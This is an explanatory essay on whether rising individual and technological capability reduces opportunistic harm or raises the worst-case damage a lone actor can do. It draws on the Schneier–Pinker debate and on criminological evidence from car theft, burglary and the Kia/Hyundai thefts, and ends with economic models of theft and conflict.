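# Rising capability, opportunistic harm and the offense-defense balance

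## The two arguments and the terms they use

Over the past few centuries people have become richer, healthier and better educated, and their tools have become far more powerful. Writers on crime, security and technology draw opposite conclusions from this about how much people will harm one another. Some expect less harm, because capable people are harder to victimize. Others expect the worst harm to become more severe, because the few people who want to do great damage gain better means of doing it. Both can be right, because burglaries can become rarer while the number of people a single attacker could kill rises. The useful question is which effect is larger, in which fields and for how long.

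Anyone who wants a ride home can steal an unlocked bicycle from outside a shop in a few seconds. If the bicycle has a steel lock, the thief needs a cutting tool, a minute or two of noisy work and the nerve to do it in front of passers-by, so most people who would have taken it unlocked leave it alone.

A man who has decided to kill strangers in a crowd must, if he has a knife, reach his victims one at a time while the rest run away. Resilience's *Technology that empowers the individual can threaten all of us* (2021) quotes newspaper columnist Molly Ivins, who joked in 1993 that if Americans swapped guns for knives, they would become "a whole nation of great runners". If the man has a bomb, running does not help. His wish is the same in both cases. If he finds a door locked, he will probably look for another entrance.

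### Opportunistic and determined harm

Stealing the unlocked bicycle is *opportunistic harm*, which someone does because it is easy and benefits them at that moment. If the effort rises, they give up or go elsewhere. The killer is doing *determined harm*, which someone pursues for its own sake or for a fixed goal, even when it takes great effort. *Effort* here includes the time, skill and money a person needs to harm a given target, and the risk they must take. A camera above the bicycle rack therefore raises the effort of theft by adding risk, even though it makes the lock no harder to cut.

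Capability comes in two forms, and either can protect people or hurt them. *Individual capability* is what a person can do through skill, education, health and wealth. *Tool capability* is what the available technology lets a person with a given level of skill do. The two spread at very different speeds. A chemistry degree takes years to earn and stays with its holder, while a cordless grinder works for anyone who buys one.

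*Destructive reach* is the greatest damage one person or small group can do with the tools available to them. It is an upper limit, so it can rise for a long time without anyone doing close to that much damage.

The line between opportunistic and determined harm is blurry. We can imagine that everyone who might commit a certain harm has a limit, the most effort they would spend on it. Raising the required effort stops only the people whose limits lie between the old level and the new one. Opportunists are the people with low limits. A man who steals bicycles for a living carries a grinder and watches a rack for an hour, so an ordinary lock does not stop him. But two good locks on a cheap bicycle will make him move on, because the resale price no longer justifies the effort.

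In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses people who want to kill as many others as possible. He grants that building a biological weapon might take months even with an AI system guiding each step, and that most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. Their motive is far from petty opportunism, yet the effort can still stop them. Amodei contrasts them with ideological terrorists such as the hijackers of September 11, 2001, who put in the time. The comparison implies that effort currently holds back some people who badly want to do harm, and that a tool that reduces the effort would remove that restraint.

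### Why harm might fall: harder targets

The optimistic argument, which can go by the name of the harder-targets argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Capability grows on the side of the potential victims.
2. This growth raises the effort of harming them.
3. Much harm is sensitive to effort.
4. So that harm falls.

The bicycle's owner can afford a lock, the lock is better than the one their parents had, and the casual thief has a low limit. The conclusion covers only the part of harm that effort can influence. Whether harm "falls" also depends on whose harm is counted, because a thief who walks away from a locked bicycle may take an unlocked one in the next street. Criminologists call a shift to another target, place, method or type of crime *displacement*. When displacement is complete, the lock protects its owner without making the town safer.

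The argument holds even if people become no kinder. Someone who would steal an unlocked bicycle today may be just as willing to steal in twenty years but find nothing worth the effort.

### Why the worst harm might grow: destructive reach

The pessimistic argument, or destructive-reach argument, starts from the same growth in capability:

1. Growing capability, and tool capability above all, raises destructive reach.
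2. Effort does not deter some of the people who want to do great damage.
3. More people gain access to the powerful tools.
4. So the worst harms grow.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier has made this case for years, including in *Our Security Models Will Never Work* (2013). He concedes that technology strengthens defenders as well as attackers, and that for the most part "society still wins" because attackers cannot do enough damage to bring down the social system around them. He doubts that this will last. He argues that technology will eventually let a hobbyist set off a nuclear weapon or print a lethal virus, and that this technology will later become cheap. He expects governments to respond with bans and surveillance, which will keep dangerous technology away from amateurs better than from professionals and will not work perfectly against either. He prefers resilience, meaning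 systems that survive a devastating attack, though he suspects that even resilience only delays the problem.

The centre of the essay is a claim about numbers. As it gets easier for one member of a group to destroy the whole group, and as the group grows, the chance that somebody does it "approaches certainty". The reasoning is standard probability. If each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of doing it in a given year, the probability that at least one of them does is

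1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With eight billion people and a *p* of one in a trillion, the overall chance is about 0.8 per cent a year, or about 55 per cent over a century. With a *p* of one in a hundred billion, it is nearly 8 per cent a year and a near certainty over a century. These values of *p* are illustrative. Nobody knows the true value, and it may change with the tools people have and who is watching them. The formula shows that a large population can turn a negligible chance per person into a serious one overall, but not whether *p* is large enough for this to happen.

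### Schneier's reply to Pinker

The two arguments met most directly in January 2017, when Schneier replied to the Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* Pinker's book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* documents a long decline in violence. Schneier accepts the decline but adds two caveats. The minor one is that Pinker's trends span decades and centuries, while most people care about next year, and violence rises and falls from year to year.

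His main caveat is that Pinker's trends, which reflect better morals and better technology, describe "the average person with the average technology". Schneier's own trend draws on the same two things but follows the outliers, "the most extreme person with the most extreme technology". If the typical resident of a city of a million people grows gentler every year, you can infer almost nothing from the average about the most violent resident, and nothing about what that resident can buy.

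Schneier then contrasts Pinker's trends, which are noisy but "strongly linear" in the long run, with his own, which "seem to be exponential". He argues that anyone who expects Pinker's improvements to continue is betting that society's gradual moral improvement will stay ahead of the growing ability of an extreme few to destroy everything. Schneier would not take that bet with much confidence, though he allows that some other factor may keep the two trends from crossing. Pinker observes that past prophecies of doom have all failed, but Schneier replies that an exponential curve looks harmless for a long time, so the past is a poor guide to where it leads.

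If Schneier has the shapes right, his exponential curve will eventually overtake the straight line, and only the date is uncertain. But he gives no measurements for the curve. The two lines also lack a common scale, since one tracks things like killings per head of population and the other tracks the most damage an individual could do. Saying that they cross requires converting both to a single quantity, such as expected deaths per year. That conversion depends on the probability that somebody will actually do the damage they are capable of, which neither trend includes.

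Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment now*, breaks this missing quantity into stages, each a small fraction of the one before: the proportion of people who want to commit mass murder, the proportion of those with the competence to make an effective cyber or biological weapon, the proportion of their schemes that succeed, and the proportion of successes that end civilisation instead of causing a disaster "after which life goes on".

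Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person in a million wants to commit mass murder and one in ten thousand has the skill to make a weapon for it. If the wish and the skill are independent, about one person alive has both. Amodei suspects that the true overlap is smaller, because someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Now suppose that a tool supplies the skill to anyone who asks. The number of people with both rises to eight thousand, even though no more people want to commit mass murder than before. This is Amodei's fear about powerful AI. It uses Pinker's own method to challenge his conclusion, since the chain of slivers is reassuring only while few people have the skill.

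Pinker also objects that nobody can put honest numbers on such events. In a newspaper essay adapted from the book, he calls a stated probability for a highly improbable event in a complex system "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". He thinks pessimists' estimates run high, partly because audiences see prophets of doom as serious people. He may well be right about that, but his objection weakens a confident low estimate as much as a confident high one.

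Pinker also bet on the question with the astronomer Martin Rees. Their joint essay, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), gives the terms. Rees bet that a single act of bioterror or biological accident, beginning no later than the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400. Covid-19 then far exceeded the casualty threshold, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. In January 2021 they agreed to postpone settling it because they could not rule out a laboratory leak, and that June they conceded that they might never settle it.

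Pinker and Rees still disagreed after the pandemic. Pinker holds that lone geniuses rarely achieve technological feats, and that complex plots tend to fail through mishap, incompetence, defection or surveillance. Rees replies that even one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world. Both claims can be true, because Pinker's is about how often such an attack would succeed and Rees's is about how much damage a success would do. Rare, very large events can account for most of the total damage.

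### The premises in dispute

Few people deny that potential victims have grown more capable. It is less clear whether this makes them harder to harm, because attackers can get the same technology. Schneier (2012), in *How Changing Technology Affects Security*, describes society using new technology to limit what attackers can get away with, while attackers use it to get away with more. In the 2013 essay, Schneier goes further, arguing that attackers generally benefit before defenders do because they are nimbler than police forces and ignore laws and ethics. The harder-targets argument therefore depends on a claim about the *offense-defense balance*, which is how easy it is to carry out an attack compared with defending against it. This balance may differ from one kind of harm to another.

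Whether much harm is sensitive to effort is also an open question, and the long decline in violence cannot settle it. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on AI, points out that interpersonal violence fell over the same four centuries in which science most increased the power of individuals. He calls the optimistic reading of this the "Kumbaya" model and the pessimistic alternative the "Armageddon" model. In the Kumbaya model, violence fell because empathy and coordination grew, along with norms and institutions to match. If that is the cause, violence could have fallen without anyone becoming harder to hurt. Better morals therefore explain Pinker's data at least as well as harder targets do. Distinguishing the two explanations would require cases where the effort needed to do harm changed but people's morals did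 not.

The most basic dispute about the pessimistic argument is whether the damage one person can do has grown at all. The technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that it has in *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a 2012 essay on his blog The Technium that he later revised with AI in mind. Kelly asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill alone, and the answer was several hundred. He believes someone could have killed as many long ago with fire or poison, or by sinking a ship. He also argues that more powerful weapons need more people to build and run them, and any of those people may refuse or talk. Kelly's evidence concerns what lone killers have done so far, while Schneier's claim is mostly about what they will be able to do, so Schneier could still be right even if Kelly is right about the past.

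Amodei and Kelly are similarly divided over the premise that access will spread. Amodei expects AI to supply the expertise that a loner lacks. Kelly grants that this may become possible, but adds that society can use the same AI to detect and block a loner's plot. Everyone in the debate accepts that there are some people whom effort does not deter. They disagree about how many there are, and about whether those people would choose the deadliest method available to them. Amodei says the best objection to his own view is this gap between what a tool makes possible and what bad actors actually do with it, but he considers the gap flimsy protection.

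The pessimists fear what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", which is a simple, cheap procedure that a person with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Whether a procedure counts depends partly on the defences against it, since a pathogen that devastates one population may not harm another that is already immune. Nielsen believes that someone will probably find such recipes if science continues as it has, though he says this belief rests more on intuition than proof. He suspects that physicists and chemists find the idea easier to believe than economists do because their training has given them a sense of how much remains undiscovered in the physical world.

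## Whether making harm harder reduces it: evidence from theft

Theft is a good test of the claim that much harm depends on how easy it is to do. It is common, and victims usually report a missing car because their insurers require it. Over the past thirty years, carmakers and householders have made some cars and homes much harder to steal or break into while leaving others as they were. If people steal mainly because it is easy, theft should have fallen most where the effort required rose most.

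### Opportunity and displacement

Much of the research on whether making theft harder reduces it begins with *routine activity theory*, which the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979. A theft needs a willing thief, a target worth stealing and the absence of a guardian, all in the same place at the same time. A guardian is anyone who would prevent the theft, more often a neighbour or a shop assistant than a police officer. Because a theft needs all three conditions, the number of thefts can change a lot while the number of willing thieves stays the same.

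Cohen and Felson tried to explain why crime in the United States rose after the Second World War even as people became richer. They argued that prosperity had filled homes with light, valuable goods, and that more of those homes stood empty during the day. This complicates the harder-targets argument, because for several decades growing wealth made people better targets. It began to protect them only once they, or the firms they bought from, spent some of it on security.

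*Situational crime prevention* puts the theory into practice. Its practitioners make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding by changing the setting rather than trying to reform offenders. For instance, a phone that its owner can disable remotely is worth less to a thief.

The standard objection is displacement, in which thieves move on to another target, probably one whose owner could not afford the lock. Criminologists also look for the opposite effect, *diffusion of benefits*, in which thieves avoid unprotected targets too, perhaps because they cannot tell which ones are protected. *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* (2013), a paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology, summarises reviews of such schemes, which found that displacement often does not occur, that it is only partial when it does, and that diffusion is just as likely.

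That is good evidence against complete displacement, though evaluators can only find displacement where they look for it. They can check neighbouring streets or older cars, but they will probably miss a thief who switches from stealing cars to online card fraud.

### What immobilisers did to car theft

An electronic immobiliser stops a car from starting without its own key. A transponder in the key sends an encrypted code over a weak radio signal to a receiver near the ignition lock. Until the right code arrives, the immobiliser keeps two or more of the car's electrical circuits switched off, typically those for the ignition or the fuel pump. It arms itself when the driver takes the key out.

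That last feature matters because people neglect precautions they have to remember. In a British study from 1979, researchers checked the doors, boots and windows of 1,000 parked cars in Plymouth and found 19 per cent of them insecure. After a publicity campaign urging drivers to lock up, the researchers checked another 1,000 and found 19.2 per cent insecure.

The European Union required immobilisers on all new cars from October 1998, and Australia did so from July 2001. Car theft then fell steeply in both places. Many other crimes also fell steeply across the industrialised world from the early 1990s. In *The Crime Drop and the Security Hypothesis* (2011), the criminologists Graham Farrell, Andromachi Tseloni, Jen Mailley and Nick Tilley argued that more and better security was a main cause of this general fall. They tested this *security hypothesis* on car theft in England and Wales and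 in Australia.

The fall had already happened, so they could not run an experiment. They worked out what pattern each device should have left in the data if it had caused the fall, then looked for that pattern. For England and Wales they used the British Crime Survey, in which interviewers ask a national sample about the crimes they have suffered and the security on their cars. For Australia they used police records.

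Much of the evidence fits the view that better security reduced car theft. Vehicle theft in England and Wales fell by 65 per cent between 1995 and 2007. Immobilisers came to Australia several years later, and so did the fall in theft, which reached 55 per cent between 2001 and 2007. Western Australia subsidised immobilisers from 1997 and made them compulsory in 1999, ahead of the other states, and its thefts began to decline steadily around that time. In England and Wales, thieves forced far fewer door locks as central locking spread, but the number of cars stolen through unlocked doors was about 18,000 a year in both 1993 and 2006–07. A general improvement in honesty would probably have reduced those thefts too.

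*The effectiveness of vehicle security devices* (Farrell, Tseloni and Tilley, 2011) compared cars with different sets of devices and found that thieves were up to 25 times less likely to steal a car with central locking and an immobiliser, often with an alarm as well, than a car with no security. The devices together protected a car more than their separate effects would predict.

A ratio like this can mislead because it rises when thieves switch to unprotected cars. Suppose a town has 1,000 cars, thieves take 20 of them a year, and half the owners then fit immobilisers. If thieves who meet an immobiliser give up, they might take ten unprotected cars and one protected car the next year. The protected cars are then ten times safer than the unprotected ones, and the town loses 11 cars instead of 20. If the thieves move on to unprotected cars instead, they might take 19 of those and one protected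 car. The protected cars are then 19 times safer, but the town still loses 20. A factor of 25 therefore shows a benefit to the owner, but only the total number of thefts can show whether anyone else benefits.

Cars with no security also differ from other cars in age and probably in where their owners park them. Comparisons that allow for age give much smaller effects. The Australian Institute of Criminology's paper compares cars about 15 years old. Thieves took 73.8 per 10,000 of those whose owners had added an approved immobiliser under the Western Australian scheme and 109.9 per 10,000 of those without one, so the cars with the device had about a third lower risk of theft. The effect of the device itself may be smaller if the owners who volunteered for the scheme were more careful in other ways. Among cars registered after 1991, those with immobilisers that did not meet the Australian standard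 had slightly higher theft rates than those with no immobiliser.

Still, the same paper cites a review of 16 studies from Australia, Britain, Germany and the United States, 15 of which found that immobilisers reduced theft. It also cites Dutch researchers who estimated that immobilisers cost about €1,500 per theft prevented, while each stolen car cost society €5,000 to €12,000.

### Joyriders and professionals

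The most useful evidence on opportunism is whether the stolen cars were recovered. Criminologists call a theft *temporary* if the owner gets the car back, which usually means that somebody took it for a joyride or to get home at night. If the car never turns up, they call the theft *permanent* and assume that the thief sold the car or broke it up for parts.

In England and Wales, temporary car theft, in which the owner recovers the car, fell by about three quarters between 1995 and 2006–07 and accounted for two thirds of the total decline in car theft. Permanent theft fell by more than half. The gap was wider in Australia, where temporary theft fell by 60 per cent and permanent theft by only 15 per cent.

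The gap fits the idea that opportunists will put little effort into a theft. Someone who steals a car to get home saves a few pounds in taxi fare, while someone with a buyer waiting gains thousands, which makes it worth learning a new technique or bringing better tools.

The split between temporary and permanent theft is a rough guide to motive. The police sometimes recover a car from a professional, and a joyrider may dump one where nobody finds it. Such errors would make the two groups look more alike, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. The British figures also suggest that much professional theft depends on how much effort it takes, since the number of cars that disappeared for good fell by half.

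As new cars became harder to steal, some thieves turned to older ones, whose owners were less likely to have insurance against theft. Total thefts still fell, and this shift shrank as the older cars were scrapped. An Australian study of thefts in 2000 and 2004 found the expected drop among cars less than three years old, but also a drop among cars aged 10 to 13 years, which were too old for the 2001 immobiliser rule to have affected them. Some manufacturers had fitted immobilisers early, and new rules on reusing the identification numbers of written-off cars may have helped, but the cause of the drop among older cars remains unsettled.

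### Burglary

Houses are a harder test than cars, because no regulation required the same device in every new home in Britain. *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis* (Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) used sixteen rounds of the same national survey, covering 1991 to 2012. The share of households in England and Wales that were burgled fell from 7% in 1993 to 2.1% in 2011–12.

Nearly all of the decline was in forced entries, which fell from 31 per 1,000 households in 1993 to 7 in 2006–07, a drop of 77 per cent. Unforced entries, mostly through doors and windows left open or unlocked, were 7 per 1,000 in both years. This matches the pattern for unlocked cars and is the strongest evidence in the study. There may also have been a general decline in burglars, hidden in the unforced figures because some frustrated burglars went looking for open windows. Even then, the locks would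 have redirected them.

Homes without any security had about twice the average risk in the mid-1990s and nearly eight times the average by 2008–12. Since the average risk had fallen by more than two thirds, an unprotected home was in roughly as much danger at the end of the period as at the start. The share of households without security fell from 18 per cent to 5 per cent, partly because the questionnaire listed more devices. The remaining 5 per cent were probably unusual in other ways, such as being poorer or in rougher areas, so the comparison over time is loose.

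Combinations of simple devices worked best. Houses with window locks and deadlocks had a burglary risk 13 times lower than houses with no security. With indoor lights on a timer and outdoor lights on a sensor as well, the risk was 49 times lower. In the 1990s, adding a burglar alarm improved the protection of a house that already had good locks, but after 2001 houses with both did worse than houses with the locks alone. Tseloni and colleagues suggest that burglars may take an alarm as a sign that there is something worth stealing, or that insurers' demands led people to buy poor alarms.

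The factors of 13 and 49 have the same weakness as the factor of 25 for cars, because the comparison group absorbs any displaced burglars. The protection factors also rose most after 2004–05, when burglary had stopped falling. Tseloni and colleagues attribute the rise to better devices, but burglars concentrating on the few remaining unprotected homes would also produce it. They cite a cleaner estimate from the Netherlands, where the government required burglar-resistant doors and windows in new houses, whether or not the buyer was cautious. The rule lowered the risk for those houses by 26 per cent and contributed about 5 per cent to the national fall in burglary over the following decade. The 26 per cent reduction is worthwhile, but far smaller than a factor of 49 would imply.

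### Other explanations for the fall in crime

Crime fell so widely that people have proposed many explanations other than better security. In 2004 the economist Steven Levitt attributed nearly all of the American decline to more police, more prisoners, the end of the crack cocaine epidemic and the legalisation of abortion in the 1970s, which meant fewer children grew up in circumstances that lead to crime. Others have pointed to the removal of lead from petrol, because lead damages children's brains.

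In *Why did Crime Drop?* (2014), Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni applied four tests to seventeen such explanations, and sixteen failed at least one. Several fail because they apply to only one country. Crime fell in Canada much as it did in the United States, despite different policies, and about as steeply in Europe, where some countries were imprisoning fewer people. Legalized abortion and reduced lead exposure would have lowered offending among young people first, yet offending also fell among people too old for either to have affected their childhoods. Explanations that rely on there being fewer thieves also face what the 2011 paper on car theft called the "phone theft test", because they do not explain why phone theft rose.

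Security was the only explanation that passed all four tests, and the researchers who applied the tests had proposed it themselves. That does not make it wrong, but it is a reason to examine the tests. The phone test is weaker than it seems because mobile phones went from rare to almost universal in the 1990s, so phone theft could have risen even if the number of thieves was falling. An explanation that cannot account for the whole decline may also account for part of it. For example, rising wages and longer schooling could have reduced the number of thieves while better locks discouraged the rest.

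Offenders tend to agree with the security hypothesis. When researchers interviewed offenders in four Australian states about why crime had fallen, the most common answer was better security.

The evidence that better security reduces violence is much weaker. *The Crime Drop and the Security Hypothesis* offers two conjectures about how it could. Criminal careers may begin with car theft and burglary, so preventing those crimes could mean that fewer people start. Stolen cars may also make other crimes possible, such as drive-by shootings and robberies. Under either conjecture, car theft should fall before other crimes do. But in Canada, other crimes began to fall in the mid-1990s, while car theft stayed fairly level until immobilisers arrived years later. In England and Wales, homicide kept rising until 2002, long after theft had begun to fall. There is strong evidence that making theft harder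 reduces it, but that evidence does not extend to people who want to hurt someone.

### Kia and Hyundai

In all of these cases, theft fell as security rose, but much else was changing over the same years. The United States later provided the reverse case. It did not require immobilisers, and although most manufacturers fitted them anyway, Hyundai and its sister company Kia left them out of many cheaper models. According to the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by American insurers, immobilisers were standard on only about a quarter of Hyundai and Kia models from 2015, compared with 96 per cent of models from other manufacturers.

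For years, few people noticed the omission. Then, in 2021 and 2022, videos showing how to steal these cars spread on social media. The institute reported in January 2024 that the rate of theft claims for Hyundais and Kias had risen more than tenfold between the first half of 2020 and the first half of 2023. Police in several cities found that many of the thieves were teenagers who drove the cars for fun and dumped them.

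The cars had been just as vulnerable in 2019, but stealing them took more knowledge before the videos appeared. Since skill is part of effort, the videos lowered the effort for millions of cars at once. Most of the rival explanations fail for at least this episode, because a change in policing, prison numbers or childhood lead exposure would not lead thieves to target two particular makes of car. The same makes escaped the surge in Canada, which has required immobilisers since 2007.

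In February 2023, the two companies began offering a free software update that made the cars harder to start without the key. In an August 2024 analysis, the institute found that theft claims were 53 per cent less frequent for cars with the update than for the same models without it, and that thefts of the whole car were 64 per cent less frequent. These figures may overstate the update's effect, because owners who got it may also park more carefully, and thieves who failed with one Kia may have tried another. But the analysis compared cars of the same model in the same years, so it is better than most such comparisons. The update was a modest obstacle, but it stopped around half of the thefts in a group of offenders who had taken up car theft because a video made it look easy.

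### Keyless theft

Security measures can lose their effect as thieves learn to defeat them. Steering-column locks reduced car theft when they were new, but thieves found ways past them. The immobiliser worked for longer. In the 2010s, however, carmakers increasingly sold cars that open and start without the driver taking out a key, and criminals obtained electronic devices that defeat these systems. British vehicle theft fell for two decades until 2013 and then rose by 75 per cent over the next ten years or so, according to *Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK* (2025), a study by Glantz, Williams and Greig for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. The study describes manufacturers as caught in an expensive "arms race". The trade magazine Professional Security, reporting on the study, gives the current level as about 130,000 vehicles a year.

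The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports in *Crime in England and Wales* (October 2026) that police recorded 312,231 vehicle offences in the year to June 2026, 7 per cent fewer than the year before. This includes thefts from vehicles as well as thefts of them. For thefts of whole vehicles, Bodyshop Magazine's *Nearly 100,000 vehicle thefts reported in a year* gives the national survey's estimate of about 96,000 in the year to June 2025, up from 58,000 in 2016–17. The survey covers only households, which partly explains why its estimate is lower than RUSI's.

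The survey's estimate for all theft from people and households is 2.7 million incidents a year, 77 per cent below the 1995 peak of 11.6 million. Fraud, at 4.5 million incidents, is now more common than theft.

The share of vehicle thefts in which the thief manipulated the signal of a remote locking device rose from 13 per cent in 2018–19 to 58 per cent in 2023–24, according to an analysis published by Nation.Cymru, a Welsh news site. The exact percentages are uncertain because the data come from a survey, and few people in any survey have had a vehicle stolen. When asked for figures on cars alone, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) replied that its samples were too small to give reliable ones. However, in NVCRP's *New legislation strengthens action against keyless vehicle theft*, a notice from Britain's national partnership against vehicle crime, a spokesperson for the country's police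 chiefs also says they believe that devices that manipulate these signals are involved in most recent vehicle thefts.

The people who steal cars have changed as well. At a RUSI conference in April 2026, Matt Twist, an assistant commissioner of London's Metropolitan Police, said that vehicle theft was "no longer an opportunistic crime" and blamed highly organised professional networks. Insurance Edge's *Thatcham Research welcomes new offences on car theft tech devices* (2026) reports that Thatcham Research, a British centre for vehicle security and safety, also attributes most UK vehicle thefts to organised gangs. The police and Thatcham both have an interest in making the problem look serious, and Glantz and colleagues note that there is little research on it. But the price of the devices makes the claim plausible. It is often more than £20,000, according to the RUSI study cited in The Sun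 Malaysia's *Crime gangs export stolen UK cars to Russia, Africa*. Few joyriders would pay that, whereas a gang that steals expensive cars to order can recover the money quickly, and each later theft takes little effort.

Twist seems to mean that the thefts are planned. The gangs still steal because it pays, and he cites the low risk from the justice system and the high financial rewards. They also have limits, though much higher ones than a teenager with a phone video has.

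High prices may not limit the tools to a few thieves either. Victoria Police's *800 key cloning devices seized as police confront escalating car theft* (2026) estimates that thieves now use such devices to take more than 10,000 of the about 33,000 vehicles stolen in that Australian state each year. Compulsory immobilisers had earlier helped to cut car theft in Australia by more than half.

Britain is now trying to make car theft tools harder to get, as well as cars harder to steal. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, creates offences of possessing and supplying electronic devices for vehicle theft. A suspect who has one must show a legitimate reason for it, so the police can act before a car is stolen. According to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only some of the Act's provisions came into force at the end of June, so the Act can explain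 very little of the 7 per cent fall in recorded vehicle offences.

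## Whether richer and more skilled people prey on others less

Immobilisers made cars harder to steal but did not change thieves' own lives. A general rise in wealth and skill changes the thieves too, so it could reduce harm in three ways: potential victims become harder to harm, people who might have stolen get better lawful ways to earn a living, and people who already have enough need less from others. Better options and lower need are easy to confuse. A trainee electrician who is behind on the rent badly needs money but could lose a career by stealing. A comfortable pensioner has little use for a stolen phone, even without a career to protect.

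### The offender's choice

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating a crime like any other risky decision, in which a person weighs the expected gain against the expected cost. On this view, someone steals when

*sB* > *c* + *qL* + *wt*

On the left, *s* is the chance of success and *B* is the gain. On the right, *c* is the cost of tools and trouble, *q* is the chance of punishment, *L* is the thief's loss if punished, *w* is the hourly wage the thief could earn lawfully and *t* is the hours the theft takes. The terms on the right make up the effort.

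Suppose a stolen bicycle sells for £100 and the thief succeeds four times in five, so the expected gain is £80. Tools and trouble cost £10. A 2 per cent chance of a conviction that would cost him £1,000 adds £20, and the theft takes three hours in which he could have earned £30 at work. The total cost is £60, so he steals the bicycle. If a better lock cuts his chance of success to one in two, the expected gain falls to £50 and he leaves it alone. He would also leave it alone if his wage doubled, because the total cost would rise to £90.

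But growth rarely raises only wages. In a country that has become twice as rich, people ride £200 bicycles. A thief's expected gain is now £160, and if every cost has doubled too, the total cost is £120, so he still steals the bicycle. Cohen and Felson attribute part of the post-war increase in American crime to this rise in the gain. Skill can also raise either the cost of theft or the gain from it, since a course in electronics may help one person get a job and another defeat a lock.

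Needing less is a weaker restraint than it seems. A rich thief cares less about an extra £100, but he also cares less about £30 in lost wages, so both sides of the inequality shrink. His wealth restrains him only if some of the costs are not money, such as a year in prison or his family's contempt. For someone determined to do harm, *B* is so large that ordinary changes on the right side of the inequality rarely alter the decision.

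### A model of producing and taking

The inequality leaves out how victims respond. A farmer with thieving neighbours will spend less time farming and more time on guard, which leaves less to steal. Economists study this with models of production and appropriation, where appropriation means taking what others have made or protecting what you have made. Trygve Haavelmo built the first such model in 1954, and Jack Hirshleifer revived the idea in the late 1980s. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) set out the standard version in *Economics of Conflict*.

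Two parties each have *R* hours. Party 1 spends *G*₁ of them on fighting, which includes guarding as well as raiding, and party 2 spends *G*₂. Each remaining hour produces *a* units of food, and all the food goes into one pot:

Output = *a*(2*R* − *G*₁ − *G*₂)

There are no police or courts, so the parties divide the pot by strength. Party 1's share is

*G*₁^*m* / (*G*₁^*m* + *G*₂^*m*)

This is the ratio form of a *contest success function*, a formula that calculates each side's expected success from what both sides invest. It assumes that only the ratio of the two investments matters, so expected success stays the same if both sides double theirs. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe use a more general function that drops this assumption.

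The exponent *m* measures the *decisiveness* of fighting. A party that fights twice as hard as its rival gets two thirds of the pot when *m* is 1, but about 59 per cent when *m* is 0.5. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) suggests that *m* was higher for the big armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War than for medieval feudal levies.

Party 1 wants to take home as much food as possible. Another hour of fighting increases its share of the pot but also removes *a* units from the pot, and party 1 bears its share of that loss. At its best choice the two effects balance:

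(increase in share per hour) × *a*(2*R* − *G*₁ − *G*₂) = (share) × *a*

Productivity, *a*, is on both sides and cancels. Since the parties are identical, they choose the same *G* and get half the pot each. At that point, an extra hour of fighting increases a party's share at the rate *m*/(4*G*), so

*m*/(4*G*) × 2(*R* − *G*) = 1/2, which gives *G* = *mR*/(1 + *m*)

Each party therefore spends the fraction *m*/(1 + *m*) of its time on fighting, whatever *a* and *R* are.

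Let *R* be 100 hours and *a* be 1. When *m* is 1, each party fights for 50 hours and takes home 50 units of food, half of what it would have if neither fought. When *m* is 0.5, each fights for about 33 hours and takes home 67 units. If both parties' productivity doubles, their incomes double to 100 and 133 units, but the hours of fighting stay at 50 and 33. An hour of farming produces twice as much food, but an hour of raiding also takes twice as much, so neither party has a reason to change how much it fights.

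Unequal growth can even increase the fighting. The less productive party fights more because it gives up less output for each hour away from the fields. If party 1 becomes four times as productive as party 2 and *m* is 1, Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formulas give about 42 hours of fighting for party 1 and 83 for party 2, which raises the total from 100 hours to 125. Party 2 takes two thirds of the pot, though party 1 produced nearly all of it. Skaperdas compares this to the raiders from Central Asia who conquered richer settled states, but he warns against taking the result literally. With other assumptions about production, the less productive side need not be the stronger one.

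If the parties are equally productive but differ in resources instead, with 140 hours for one and 60 for the other, each still fights for 50 hours and ends up with 50 units. Hirshleifer called this the *paradox of power*, in which the poorer side closes the gap by devoting a larger share of its resources to fighting. The result holds only if the gap is moderate. When *m* is 1 and one party has more than three times the resources of the other, the poorer party spends everything on fighting and still ends up behind.

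### Weapons and fortifications

In this model, only a lower *m* reduces total fighting between equals. An advantage for the defender ought to help too, but the model cannot show this because everything is in one pot and neither party has anything of its own to defend. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) gives a share formula with an extra term that favours one party, perhaps because that party has better technology or holds better ground. If this term makes each hour of party 1's fighting count four times as much as party 2's, and *m* is 1, party 1 cuts its fighting to 33 hours and party 2 increases its own to 67, so the total is still 100.

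Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, model two parties that each own property. Each party first decides how well to fortify its property and then how much to spend on weapons for raiding the other's. Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, explains that the security of property in this model depends on how effective weapons are against fortifications and how much a raid destroys, not on how much property there is.

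A simplified version shows why. An owner has property worth *W* and spends *H* on fortifications. A raider who spends *Z* on weapons takes a fraction θ*Z*/(*H* + θ*Z*) of the property, where θ is the effectiveness of weapons against fortifications. The raider's first pound brings in about θ*W*/*H* pounds, so raiding is not worth starting once *H* reaches θ*W*. If θ is 0.1, the owner can prevent every raid by spending a tenth of what the property is worth. That share stays the same if the property doubles in value, but it halves if better locks halve θ.

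If raids destroy nothing, the owner does best to pay for complete protection when θ is 0.5 or less. Above 0.5, complete protection costs too much and the owner accepts some losses. Installing an immobiliser is like lowering θ, because it is cheap for the owner but hard for a thief to defeat.

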